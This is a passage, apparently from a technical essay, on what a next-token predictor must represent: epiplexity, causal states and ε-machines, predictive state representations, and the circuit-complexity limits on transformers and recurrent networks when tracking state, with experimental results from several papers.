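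The bound is another form of the break-even rule, and it permits the same omissions. Suppose the true process needs a program of 10 million bits. Solomonoff's predictor could then give the culprit a probability of only one in six in each of nearly four million novels without violating the bound, even if the true process would give that culprit a probability of one.

The theorem also implies little about what a predictor contains. Solomonoff's predictor combines the predictions of many programs, and those it gives the most weight need not describe the world as we do. A very short program for human writing might simulate the laws of physics from some early state of the universe and then output what people wrote. It would contain particles and forces, but no variable for a customer's anger or a detective's suspicions. As Finzi and colleagues observe, such simulations would need so much computation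 that no physical observer could run them. Solomonoff's predictor is also impossible to compute, because no general method can determine whether a program will eventually produce the text or run forever without doing so.

### What an observer with limited time can learn

Finzi and colleagues therefore add a time limit. Let *X* be a random dataset, and consider only programs that can calculate its probability, and generate samples like it, within *T* steps. The best of these is

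$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(X)\right]\right\}$$

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits. They define epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", as the length of *P*\*. It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can usefully extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. Random coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that gives heads and tails equal odds is already the best one. A repeating pattern such as 010101 also has very little.

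Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simpler method plots the loss during training and measures the area between the curve and its final value. If the loss over a billion training tokens averages half a bit above the final loss, the estimate is 500 million bits. This is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't a bound, and it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. The requential code of Qiu and colleagues is more rigorous but usually takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, though the two methods rank datasets similarly. Text had more epiplexity than chess games, and images had the least. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images counted as random for these networks.

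Pseudorandom generators show that an observer with limited computing time can miss even a very simple cause. These short programs stretch a random seed of, say, 128 bits into a much longer string. An observer with unlimited time could find the string's cause by trying every seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, *n* bits of output have a time-bounded entropy of almost *n* and almost constant epiplexity. Such an observer can do little better than guess each bit at even odds, even if it knows how the generator works. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. Encrypted passages in a text pose the same problem, because their shortest description includes the cause but no feasible amount of training will reveal it.

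How much an observer can learn depends on the computation between the cause and the text. Finzi and colleagues show this with elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify the rule, so the programs for rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps of each rule. The models mastered rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30, while their loss on rule 54 kept falling as training continued.

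### Structure that the generating program lacks

A predictor may also have to learn things that the generating program doesn't contain. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's detective example and test a miniature version of it. The generating program takes 32 random cells, applies rule 30 for four steps and prints the result, along with all but *h* of the original cells. The program only runs the rule forwards, but a model has to infer the missing cells from the start of the result to predict the rest. The models' loss fell to *h* bits, the uncertainty due to the missing cells, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with *h*, as would be expected if they tested all 2<sup>*h*</sup> possibilities (32 for five missing cells, 1,024 for ten).

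In an easier version, a program generates a sequence of 512 symbols from a table that gives the probability that each of eight symbols follows each of the others. The model sees only part of the table. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that uses the visible probabilities and estimates the missing ones from the sequence, although the generating program does no estimation. The researchers inferred the model's strategy from its loss, which is reasonable here because they had calculated the loss each strategy could achieve.

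The order of the text can have the same effect. When a chess record gives the moves first and the final position last, the position follows mechanically from the moves. When the position comes first, the model has to work out what game could have led to it. The second order produced higher losses and higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it judged which side was ahead more accurately, but they solved chess puzzles no better. With little computation, the difference in epiplexity disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface statistics common to both orders.

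Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, illustrates another way a predictor can end up with more structure than the generating program. Its rules fit in a few lines, yet they produce recognisable objects, such as gliders, that travel across the grid and collide. An observer with enough time can predict a distant future state by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer with less time predicts better by learning the kinds of objects, their speeds and what happens when they collide, which takes a much longer program. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life has this property under their formal definition, and they ran their experiment on rule 54, another cellular automaton that produces gliders.

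For models that predicted the final state of rule 54 directly, estimated epiplexity rose with compute. A second set of models, which worked through the intermediate states one at a time, did worse with little compute. Past a certain threshold they abruptly overtook the first set, and the estimated epiplexity of the data fell. They had probably learned the simple rule and now had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. The evidence that the first set had learned about gliders is indirect, since it comes from losses and estimated program lengths.

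A network with limited time may therefore do better to represent objects than the laws that produce them, even though the laws have a shorter description. For weather reports, it would probably gain more from representing fronts and seasons than air molecules. For letters of complaint, the writer's anger is even more useful to represent, because it affects many words and a reader can infer it from the first few. Representing a cause helps compression when the cause affects the text often enough to save more space than its description takes up, and when the network can infer it in the time available. People also have limited time to think, which may be why some of the resulting concepts resemble ours. But a network's limits differ from a person's, so the causes worth representing may differ too.

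## What must a perfect predictor keep track of?

A predictor with unlimited computing time and exact knowledge of the probabilities must keep track of every difference between pasts that affects the probabilities of what follows, and it can forget the rest. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young developed this idea in 1989. Crutchfield recalls in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) that it came out of attempts to find the structure behind chaotic systems, such as turbulent fluids, using only a series of measurements.

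### Summaries that lose nothing

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a hundred times. To predict the next tosses, you need the number of heads and the number of tails, but not their order. The two counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to predicting the future. If *h* is the past and *s*(*h*) is the summary, the condition is

$$P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid s(h))\quad\text{for every past } h.$$

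The complete record of tosses is also sufficient, as any complete record is. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains nothing that a predictor could do without. If a game of Connect Four continues until the grid is full and the players choose at random among the open columns, the number of disks in each column is a minimal sufficient statistic. The full list of moves determines those numbers but also records the order of play, which a predictor doesn't need.

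Crutchfield and Young's construction gives a minimal sufficient statistic for any process. It puts two pasts in the same class if they imply the same distribution over entire futures:

$$h\sim h'\iff P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid h').$$

These classes are the causal states. The process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine) consists of these states, the probability of each token in each state, and the state that token leads to. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved that the causal states are the only minimal summary of the past that allows predictions as good as those from the whole past, apart from relabelling and pasts with probability zero.

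They also describe how to find the classes by looking further and further ahead. The method first groups the pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token. It then splits any group whose members differ over the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, the second round separates the past 0 1 from the past 1 0.

### Why different causal states need different summaries

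The proof that a perfect predictor must separate the causal states takes four steps:

1. Suppose a predictor has the same summary of two pasts, *a* and *b*.
2. Its predictions depend only on the summary, so it gives every future the same probability after *a* as after *b*.
3. If its predictions are perfect, those are the true probabilities in both cases.
4. The two pasts therefore imply the same distribution over futures, which is the definition of being in the same causal state.

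A perfect predictor must summarise two pasts differently if they are in different causal states. It may also keep distinctions it doesn't need, but its summary always determines the causal state.

The rule could be very complicated. The proof would apply even to a predictor that stored an encrypted copy of the text. So these four steps don't guarantee the simple readout from activations that Li and colleagues require.

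The proof is about predicting entire futures, whereas a language model gives probabilities only for the next token. The proof also applies to a next-token predictor if it keeps only its summary and calculates each new summary from the old one and the latest token. Belief updating is the standard example of this.

### Updating a belief

A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. Let *b*(*i*) be the current probability that the process is in state *i*, and let *T*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*) be the probability that a process in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. After the observer sees *x*, the new belief is

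$$b'(j)=\frac{\sum_i b(i)\,T_{ij}(x)}{\sum_i\sum_k b(i)\,T_{ik}(x)}.$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of emitting *x* and ending in *j*. The denominator is the total probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

An observer who starts watching the digit process at an unknown point assigns a probability of 1/3 to each phase of the cycle. Suppose the first digit is 1. This rules out the phase that emits 0. The phase that emits 1 contributes 1/3, and the coin toss contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin toss comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 comes next. If the second digit is 0, each of these possibilities contributes 1/3, so the observer now assigns a probability of 1/2 to the fixed 0 coming next and 1/2 to the fixed 1.

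If the digits arrive in the other order, then after the 0, the next digit is the fixed 0 with probability 1/3 and the fixed 1 with probability 2/3. The 1 that follows must therefore be the fixed 1, so the observer is certain that the coin toss is next.

| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Coin toss is next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
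| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The process has three hidden states, but the observer needs all seven of these beliefs. Four are transient, meaning the observer passes through them while finding the phase and never returns. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such states as the computational effort of synchronising with the process. They hardly affect the average loss over one long sequence, because the observer knows the phase after three digits at most. They matter more for a language model, which has to synchronise again in every new document.

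The sequences 0 1 and 1 0 give the same odds for the next digit, but a step-by-step predictor needs a different summary for each. If it used the same summary for both, reading another 0 would give it the same summary for 0 1 0 and 1 0 0. Those two sequences need opposite predictions, so the best it could do is give even odds, for a loss of 0.693 nats, compared with zero for the ideal predictor.

The same reasoning works for any process. If two pasts have different distributions over futures, there is a shortest continuation whose probability differs between them. Everything before its last token has the same probability after both pasts, so the difference must lie in the prediction of that last token. A step-by-step predictor that merged the two pasts would still be merging them when it reached that token, so it would get at least one of the predictions wrong. A perfect next-token predictor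 must therefore separate all the causal states, even though its task is only to predict one token ahead.

### A state made only of predictions

A predictor can store this information without reference to hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed representing the state as the probabilities of a few future events, called tests. These probabilities must determine the probability of every other test.

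For the digit process, an observer can recover the whole belief state from the probabilities of two tests: whether the next digit is 0, and whether the next two digits are both 0. After 0 1, both probabilities are 1/2, and after 1 0, they are 1/2 and 0. The probability that the coin toss is next is twice the second probability, the probability that the fixed 0 is next is the first minus the second, and the remainder is the probability that the fixed 1 is next.

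Littman and his co-authors also allow the observer to act. In their main example, a system has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observer always sees 0, except that resetting a system already at that end gives 1. The probability of seeing a 1 on reset is 1 immediately after a reset, 1/2 after one or two floats, 3/8 after three or four, and so on down towards 1/5. No fixed number of recent actions and observations is enough to predict this exactly, because the last reset may have come before them. But it is enough to keep track of two predictions, the probability of seeing a 1 if the system is reset now and the probability if it is reset after one more float.

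Updating those two numbers takes a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues prove that if every test's probability has to be a weighted sum of the chosen tests' probabilities, we never need to choose more tests than there are hidden states. For a process with *n* hidden states, we can describe each test by a list of *n* numbers, its probability from each starting state. At most *n* of these lists can be linearly independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those.

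This complicates the dispute over world models, because for this process, the claim that a network knows the coin toss is next contains exactly the same information as the claim that it only stores probabilities for the next two digits.

### How much memory prediction takes

The statistical complexity *C* of a process is the entropy of its causal states, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the current one. By the minimality theorem, no other summary of the past that predicts perfectly can have lower entropy. Excess entropy *E* is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future, which is how much knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. Its definition doesn't refer to states.

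*E* is never greater than *C*. A causal state tells us as much about the future as the entire past does, so *E* equals the mutual information between the causal state and the future. That can't exceed the entropy of the causal state, since a variable can't give more information about something else than it contains. In symbols,

$$E=I(\text{past};\text{future})=I(\text{causal state};\text{future})\le H(\text{causal state})=C.$$

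Both quantities are zero for a series of independent coin tosses. For the digit process, both are log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, once the observer has found the phase, because the future digits eventually reveal which phase the process was in.

*E* can also be much smaller than *C*. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2018) gives the example of a process that never emits two 0s in a row. After a 1 it chooses the next digit by a fair coin toss, and after a 0 it always emits 1. A predictor has to remember the last digit, which is 1 two thirds of the time, so *C* is 0.918 bits. But *E* is only 0.252 bits, because when the next digit is 1, as it usually is, the last digit could have been either, so only part of what the predictor had to remember can be recovered from the future digits. The statistical dependence between the two halves of a text is therefore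 a lower bound on the memory a perfect step-by-step predictor needs, and the actual amount may be several times higher.

### Small generators that are hard to follow

A process with only two hidden states can require infinitely many belief states. Suppose that in state A the process always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it either emits 1 and stays in B or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

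An observer who sees a 0 knows that the process has just entered A. Each 1 after that makes B more likely. After *n* 1s in a row, the updating formula gives

$$P(\text{B})=\frac{n}{n+1},\qquad P(\text{next digit is }0)=\frac{n}{2(n+1)}.$$

The probability of a 0 is therefore 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on. It approaches 1/2 but never repeats, so each run length is a separate causal state. The process spends half its time in each hidden state, so one bit is enough to record which one it is in, but the statistical complexity of its output is about 2.71 bits.

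The generator needs less memory than an observer because it is always in a definite state and never has to infer which one. An observer has to keep a probability for each state, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values if the tokens don't reveal the state. Similarly, the writer of a letter of complaint is either angry or not, while the reader's estimate of that anger may shift a little with every word. The observer's beliefs can also be much more complicated than a list of run lengths. Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle.

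The theorem requires infinitely many states only for exact prediction, and a predictor that is allowed a tiny error can use far fewer. For the two-state process, it could count consecutive 1s up to nine and treat all longer runs alike. Once it has seen its first 0, its excess loss with these eleven states is less than a millionth of a nat per token.

### How much of the cause the theory recovers

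Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use the word "causal" in an extremely weak sense, which they trace to David Hume. In this sense, one kind of event regularly follows another, here with fixed probabilities. If two hidden situations lead to the same distribution over futures, they belong to the same causal state, however different they are in other ways. A belief state can therefore contain more information than is needed for prediction, because it may keep separate probabilities for hidden states that lead to the same distribution over futures.

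Different mechanisms can also generate the same process. The two-state generator and its ε-machine, which has infinitely many states, emit sequences with the same probabilities. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any pair of sequences, such as the two sides of a conversation, could have come from two agents that respond to each other. Even if a single novelist wrote both sides of a dialogue, some two-agent mechanism would generate them with the same probabilities, so we can't infer that there were two agents just because a two-agent account fits.

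The choice of mechanism can still affect how much a predictor has to store. Suppose two agents have three hidden states each, and the second has two actions. In Ehrlich and colleagues' construction, a belief about the whole system takes 17 numbers. If the agents' initial states are independent, separate beliefs about each agent hold the same information in 7 numbers.

Exact equivalence is also an extremely demanding standard for real text. If a mystery novel spells "colour" with a *u* on the first page, the probability of "favour" two hundred pages later changes slightly, so a perfect predictor must keep track of the spelling as carefully as the murderer's identity. Two long human documents probably never have exactly the same distribution over continuations, unless one repeats the other. In that case, almost no two long documents would share a causal state, and the theorem would imply only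 that a perfect predictor must remember nearly everything. To explain why a predictor should represent the plot before the spelling, we need to know how much each distinction lowers the loss, and the causal states do not contain that information.

### Smaller states of other kinds

*C* is the minimum only for summaries that put each past into a definite class, and other measures of size can give a different answer. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes an infinite table with a row for every past and a column for every finite future, in which each entry is the probability of that future after that past. The rank of the table is the number of columns needed to produce all the others as weighted sums. The paper shows that a process with *k* hidden states has a rank of at most *k*, but a low rank does not guarantee a small number of hidden states. It cites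 a process, found by Herbert Jaeger, that has a rank of 3 but that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A predictor can still follow this process exactly with three numbers.

Singh and colleagues explain that this is possible because the weights in a predictive representation can be negative, while a hidden Markov model uses only probabilities. A neural network also computes with negative numbers, so its internal state doesn't have to look like a set of beliefs about hidden states, even when it predicts perfectly.

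Quantum memory is another way to reduce the storage a predictor needs. The process that never emits two 0s in a row has two causal states, and both can lead to a 1. A quantum device can store them as two overlapping quantum states, which no measurement can tell apart with certainty. This reduces the memory from 0.918 bits to about 0.55. The two causal states still have different representations, as the separation proof requires. Language models run on ordinary computers, so they cannot use this method, but it shows that *C* is not the minimum memory for every physical predictor.

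### A predictor that can reread the text

The argument about step-by-step predictors assumes that the predictor keeps only a summary of the text. That is true of a recurrent network, which passes a fixed-size list of numbers from one token to the next. A transformer, however, has access to every token in its context. That context is already a sufficient statistic, so a transformer can satisfy the theorem without compressing anything.

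After either 0 1 or 1 0, for example, a transformer may give even odds for the next digit without computing anything that distinguishes the two strings. If the next digit is 0, it can use all three digits to predict 0 after 0 1 0 and 1 after 1 0 0. The digit process produces only six different three-digit strings, and each determines the phase. A table with six entries can therefore predict perfectly after the third digit without updating a belief.

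Chedid separates two sources of excess loss. If *q* is the distribution that a predictor calculates from a summary *s*, and *y* is the next token, then

$$\text{excess loss}=\underbrace{I(\text{past};y\mid s)}_{\text{information the summary lost}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid s)\,\|\,q\big)\big]}_{\text{error in using the summary}}.$$

When the summary is the whole context, the first term is zero and any excess loss comes from the second. Cao and Vempala's factoring problem is an example, since the context determines the answer. So for a transformer, the theory of causal states specifies which contexts must eventually receive different predictions, but it doesn't imply that the network must compute a state as an intermediate step.

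A transformer may still benefit from computing a state, because later positions can reuse results from earlier ones and it has only a fixed number of layers to compute each prediction. On some tasks, such as simulating certain automata, these limits may make computing a state almost necessary. Shai and colleagues found belief states in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, a result that the separation theorem alone did not guarantee.

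## On which tasks is tracking a hidden state unavoidable?

Suppose a text lists what happens to a light switch that starts off ("flip, leave, flip, flip, leave") and then states whether the light is on. The light is on exactly when the number of flips is odd, so a predictor must take account of every entry to predict the last word reliably. Tasks like this come closest to forcing a predictor to work out a hidden state. Computer scientists have proved exactly how much memory they require, but the results on how much computation they require depend on unproven assumptions.

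### Counting the states

The switch is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. Some states are accepting (here, "on"), and the automaton recognises the strings that lead to one of them. A set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise is called a regular language.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives the smallest number of states a deterministic automaton needs to recognize a language. Two strings are equivalent if every continuation leads to acceptance after both or after neither. A language is regular if and only if its strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest automaton has one state per class. These classes are like causal states, with acceptance in place of probabilities, and a predictor that reads the text once must also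 distinguish them. If its memory has fewer possible configurations than there are classes, two strings from different classes must leave it in the same configuration, and for some continuation it will give the wrong answer after one of them.

With *N* classes, the memory therefore needs at least *N* configurations, or log₂ *N* bits. For the light switch that is one bit, but missing a single entry can make that bit useless. If each entry is a flip with probability one half, a predictor that has missed one entry can only give even odds on the light, and its loss is 0.693 nats, the same as if it had read nothing. The effect of a missed entry depends on the data as well as the rule. If only one entry in a hundred were a flip, a predictor that had missed one entry would still be right 99 per cent of the time, with a loss of 0.056 nats.

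Now suppose five balls lie in a row, and the text lists swaps such as "swap positions 1 and 3, swap positions 3 and 5". There are 120 possible orders. If later questions can be about any ball, each order is a separate class, and the predictor needs about 6.9 bits. If they are always about ball 5, it only has to remember which of five positions that ball is in, which takes 2.3 bits. Missing a swap does less harm here. If each swap exchanges two random positions, a predictor that missed one still has a 60 per cent chance of naming the right position. Its loss is 1.23 nats, compared with 1.61 for a blind guess.

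### Having the information and computing the answer

The memory bound doesn't apply to transformers, because they can reread the whole list, but they still have to compute the answer in a fixed number of layers.

A transformer can work out the light switch's final position without tracking it through each flip. An attention layer can average over all the entries to get the proportion of flips, and hence their number. The feed-forward step that follows can check whether that number is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a single transformer layer is enough.

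Counting works for flips because their order makes no difference, but the order of swaps does matter. Starting from A B C, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives B C A, while the opposite order gives C A B. A predictor that only counts how often each swap occurs can't distinguish the two results.

### Why five balls may be too many

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it corresponds to the time taken if all the gates work at once. Two classes of problems matter here:

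- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially, and a gate may check whether at least *k* of its inputs are 1. The light switch is in this class.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of steps.

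Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

In 1986, David Barrington proved that working out the result of a list of rearrangements of five balls is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because every such problem can be rewritten as a list of this kind. To compute "A and B", he uses two lists of moves. The first sends the balls round a certain cycle if A is true and has no effect otherwise, and the second does the same for B with a different cycle. He performs A's list, then B's, then undoes A's, then undoes B's. If either statement is false, everything cancels. If both are true, the moves need not cancel, because order matters. With five balls, there are cycles for which the result is another cycle through all five, which can then stand for "A and B" in a longer formula. With four balls or fewer, repeating this construction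 eventually produces lists that always cancel. Since the final cycle moves every ball, the position of any one ball reveals the answer. Following one ball is therefore no easier to do in parallel than following all five, though it takes less memory.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that TC⁰ contains everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute, provided its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, no such transformer can track the five balls through lists of every length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) extended the result to S4 and Mamba. These networks carry a state from token to token, but the matrix that updates it is either the same every time or diagonal, so the product of these matrices doesn't depend on their order. An ordinary recurrent network with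 one layer can track the balls through lists of any length.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained networks on three tasks with 60 states each. The first was addition modulo 60. The second used the 60 rearrangements of five balls that take an even number of swaps, which are enough for Barrington's theorem. In the third, order matters but the task is still in TC⁰. One-layer recurrent networks learned all three tasks at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer lists on both the second and third tasks. Either these networks can't represent a fixed-depth solution to the third task, or one is hard to find by training.

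### Shortcuts to the right state

The impossibility result doesn't rule out a transformer that handles every list up to some length, or one whose depth grows slowly. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of updates, *T*. They prove that shortcuts always exist, and that some are very shallow:

| Task | Layers that suffice for *T* updates |
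|---|---|
| Any finite automaton, including the five balls | Proportional to log *T* |
| Any solvable automaton, such as the light switch or four balls | Fixed by the number of states, whatever *T* is |
| Position in a corridor with a wall at each end | 2 |

The general construction combines moves instead of following the balls. The effect of four moves is the effect of the first two followed by the effect of the last two, and the network can work out both halves at the same time. Each position holds the combined effect of two moves after one round, four after two rounds, and eight after three. Seven rounds are enough for a hundred moves. The network reaches the right final order without computing the order after, say, move 37.

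These bounds hold only if the network is wide enough. In the general construction, the width grows at most with the square of the number of states. The result for solvable automata uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks such automata down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can overwrite. The resulting network's depth doesn't depend on *T*, but its permitted width grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, and the theorem gives no practical way to find the decomposition. The two-layer network for the corridor also needs an operation that takes the maximum of several values. For non-solvable automata, such as the five balls, Liu and colleagues prove that no network of fixed depth can work for every length *T* if its width is polynomial in *T* and its precision logarithmic, again unless TC⁰ and NC¹ coincide.

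This limit hardly matters for texts of realistic length because logarithms grow so slowly. According to *T²MLR* (2026), the shallowest solution that transformers are known to be able to learn for five objects takes log₂ *N* layers for *N* moves, rounded up. At that rate, thirty layers would cover about a billion moves, and the practical difficulty is learning the solution.

Training can find shortcuts, though not dependably. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to give the state of 19 automata after each input in sequences of 100. For every automaton, including the one with five balls, the best of 20 runs was over 99 per cent accurate. Training covered at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to explain the accuracy. But individual runs were unstable, and the solutions were brittle. Networks that had learned the light switch from sequences in which,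 on average, half the inputs were flips became less accurate when flips were rarer or more common, and when sequences were longer. We should expect this if a network counts the flips and has learned which counts are odd only for the counts it has seen. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in the same tests.

### The two methods that language models learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside transformers to see which method they use. They generated a million lists of 100 rearrangements of three objects, and another million for five objects, then trained language models to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. They mostly used a pretrained model with 160 million parameters.

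"(How) Do Language Models Track State?" tests for four methods: following the objects one move at a time, computing the answer in a fixed number of layers, combining moves in ever larger groups, and a mixture that starts with parity. The parity of an order is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Finding the parity is the light-switch problem again, so a network can do it by counting. For five objects, knowing the parity rules out 60 of the 120 orders, and the network can find the right one among the rest by combining moves.

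Each method should leave different traces, so the researchers trained linear probes to read the order of the objects from each layer. They also ran the model on two lists that differed only in the first move, and copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones affected the answer. In every case, the results fitted either the grouping method or the mixture. The longest list for which a probe could read the answer grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the size of the groups. The researchers found no evidence that any model followed the objects one move at a time.

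The models that started with parity had attention heads that concentrated on odd moves. For five objects, the clearest such head did so at 84 per cent of the list lengths examined, while the clearest head in a model that only grouped moves did so at 6 per cent. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that only grouped moves generally performed better on lists longer than those in training.

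These networks have a readable representation of the final state, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires. The networks' earlier layers instead represent what the last few moves would do to any starting order, which is knowledge of how the state changes but not a simulation of the changes. The experiment's implications for text prediction are less clear, because the models received the correct order after every move, and ordinary writing rarely provides this. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

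### Recurrence and written-out steps

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the ball task into genuine next-token prediction. Their training texts are logs of Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of variables and occasional print statements reveal some of those values. They fine-tuned a transformer with 600 million parameters on logs of 64 commands with five variables. It tracked simple swaps less accurately as the print statements became sparser, and it did not learn to track arbitrary rearrangements.

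They also trained several networks from scratch. One of them, a recurrent network called DeltaNet, learned the task and kept working on logs longer than those in training, but only with a change to its update rule. Suppose a network stores the light switch's state as +1 for "on" and −1 for "off". Each flip then multiplies the stored number by −1. A network that can multiply only by factors between 0 and 1 can shrink the number but never change its sign. The change to DeltaNet removed this restriction. *M²RNN* (2026) explains that many recent recurrent networks still have it and so can't solve even parity. In the modified DeltaNet, the tracking depended on a single component. Restoring the restriction there ruined the predictions, while restoring it in any other component made no difference.

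Other designs confirm that the benefit comes from recurrence. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) tested networks that mix their stored numbers in small blocks at each update. These networks solved the task for two to five objects, as an LSTM did. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a transformer that feeds its internal state back in at the next token. With no extra layers, it solved the five-object task at every length in the training range.

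Recurrent networks have the opposite weakness, since their fixed-size memory can't hold a long list. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both difficulties in a task with a long list of bits and five pointers to positions in it. A series of swaps rearranges the pointers, and the next token is the bit the first pointer indicates after the last swap. The paper proves that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve this task at any length. A recurrent network of fixed size can't, and neither can a fixed-depth transformer unless TC⁰ = NC¹. In the experiments, the hybrid was close to perfect, while the other two got worse as the lists grew.

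A transformer can also get recurrence by writing out intermediate states. If it writes down the order of the balls after each move, the next order depends only on the last one written and the next move, so the text serves as memory. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that, under standard conjectures, a transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the input's length. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and to favour recent tokens, the networks stayed perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training.

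Writing out intermediate steps helps a model answer a question, but it doesn't directly help the model predict a text whose writer left those steps out. If a story lists forty swaps and then names a ball, the model has to assign probabilities to that name without writing out steps first.

### How often does ordinary text pose such tasks?

How hard it is to track the state a text describes depends on how the text describes changes. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that tracking a chessboard is as hard as tracking the five balls if the notation gives only the squares a piece leaves and enters. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the problem easier. "Alice and Carl trade coins" is a hard update because the result depends on what each of them had before. "Mary put the keys in the drawer" replaces the keys' earlier location, so a predictor only has to find the latest mention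 of the keys. Everyday prose probably contains far more replacements than swaps, and human readers would also get confused by a long run of swaps if the text never said who ended up with what.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on real text. It compares a transformer with a hybrid in which recurrent layers replace three quarters of the attention layers. Both models have about seven billion parameters and almost the same training recipe. In prose, the hybrid's average loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and 0.024 nats lower on function words. The difference almost vanished on long phrases that had already appeared in the text, which attention can copy.

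Li and Merrill suggest that the hybrid is better at following the situation a text describes. If John gives Mary a book and Mary then picks up her ___, "reading glasses" becomes more likely. The hybrid's advantage of 0.038 nats means that it gave the actual word about 4 per cent more probability on average. The transformer must be able to do some of this tracking too, so the advantage doesn't measure the full value of tracking. The advantage could also have other causes, such as faster learning. Merrill, Li and colleagues found that the same hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens.

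In a controlled test, Li and Merrill gave the models a text that assigned different attributes to two people, added filler, and asked which person had a given attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every length of filler, while the transformer fell below chance at some. But the attributes never changed in the text, so an attention layer could have looked up the answer. The theory of circuits doesn't predict that a transformer would fail at this, so its difficulty must come from what it learned. The hybrid's lead on ordinary text may therefore have little to do with the kind of tracking that Barrington's theorem shows to be hard.

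Real situations also differ from the five balls in ways the theorem doesn't address. New people and objects keep appearing, so the state has no fixed size. Some changes are also hidden. For example, a program might swap two variables only if a random number is below one half. A predictor then has to keep probabilities for both outcomes until a print statement reveals which one occurred. Siems and colleagues, who give this example, show that recurrent networks with linear updates can be worse at this than those with nonlinear updates.

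## How far do short contexts and surface statistics get?

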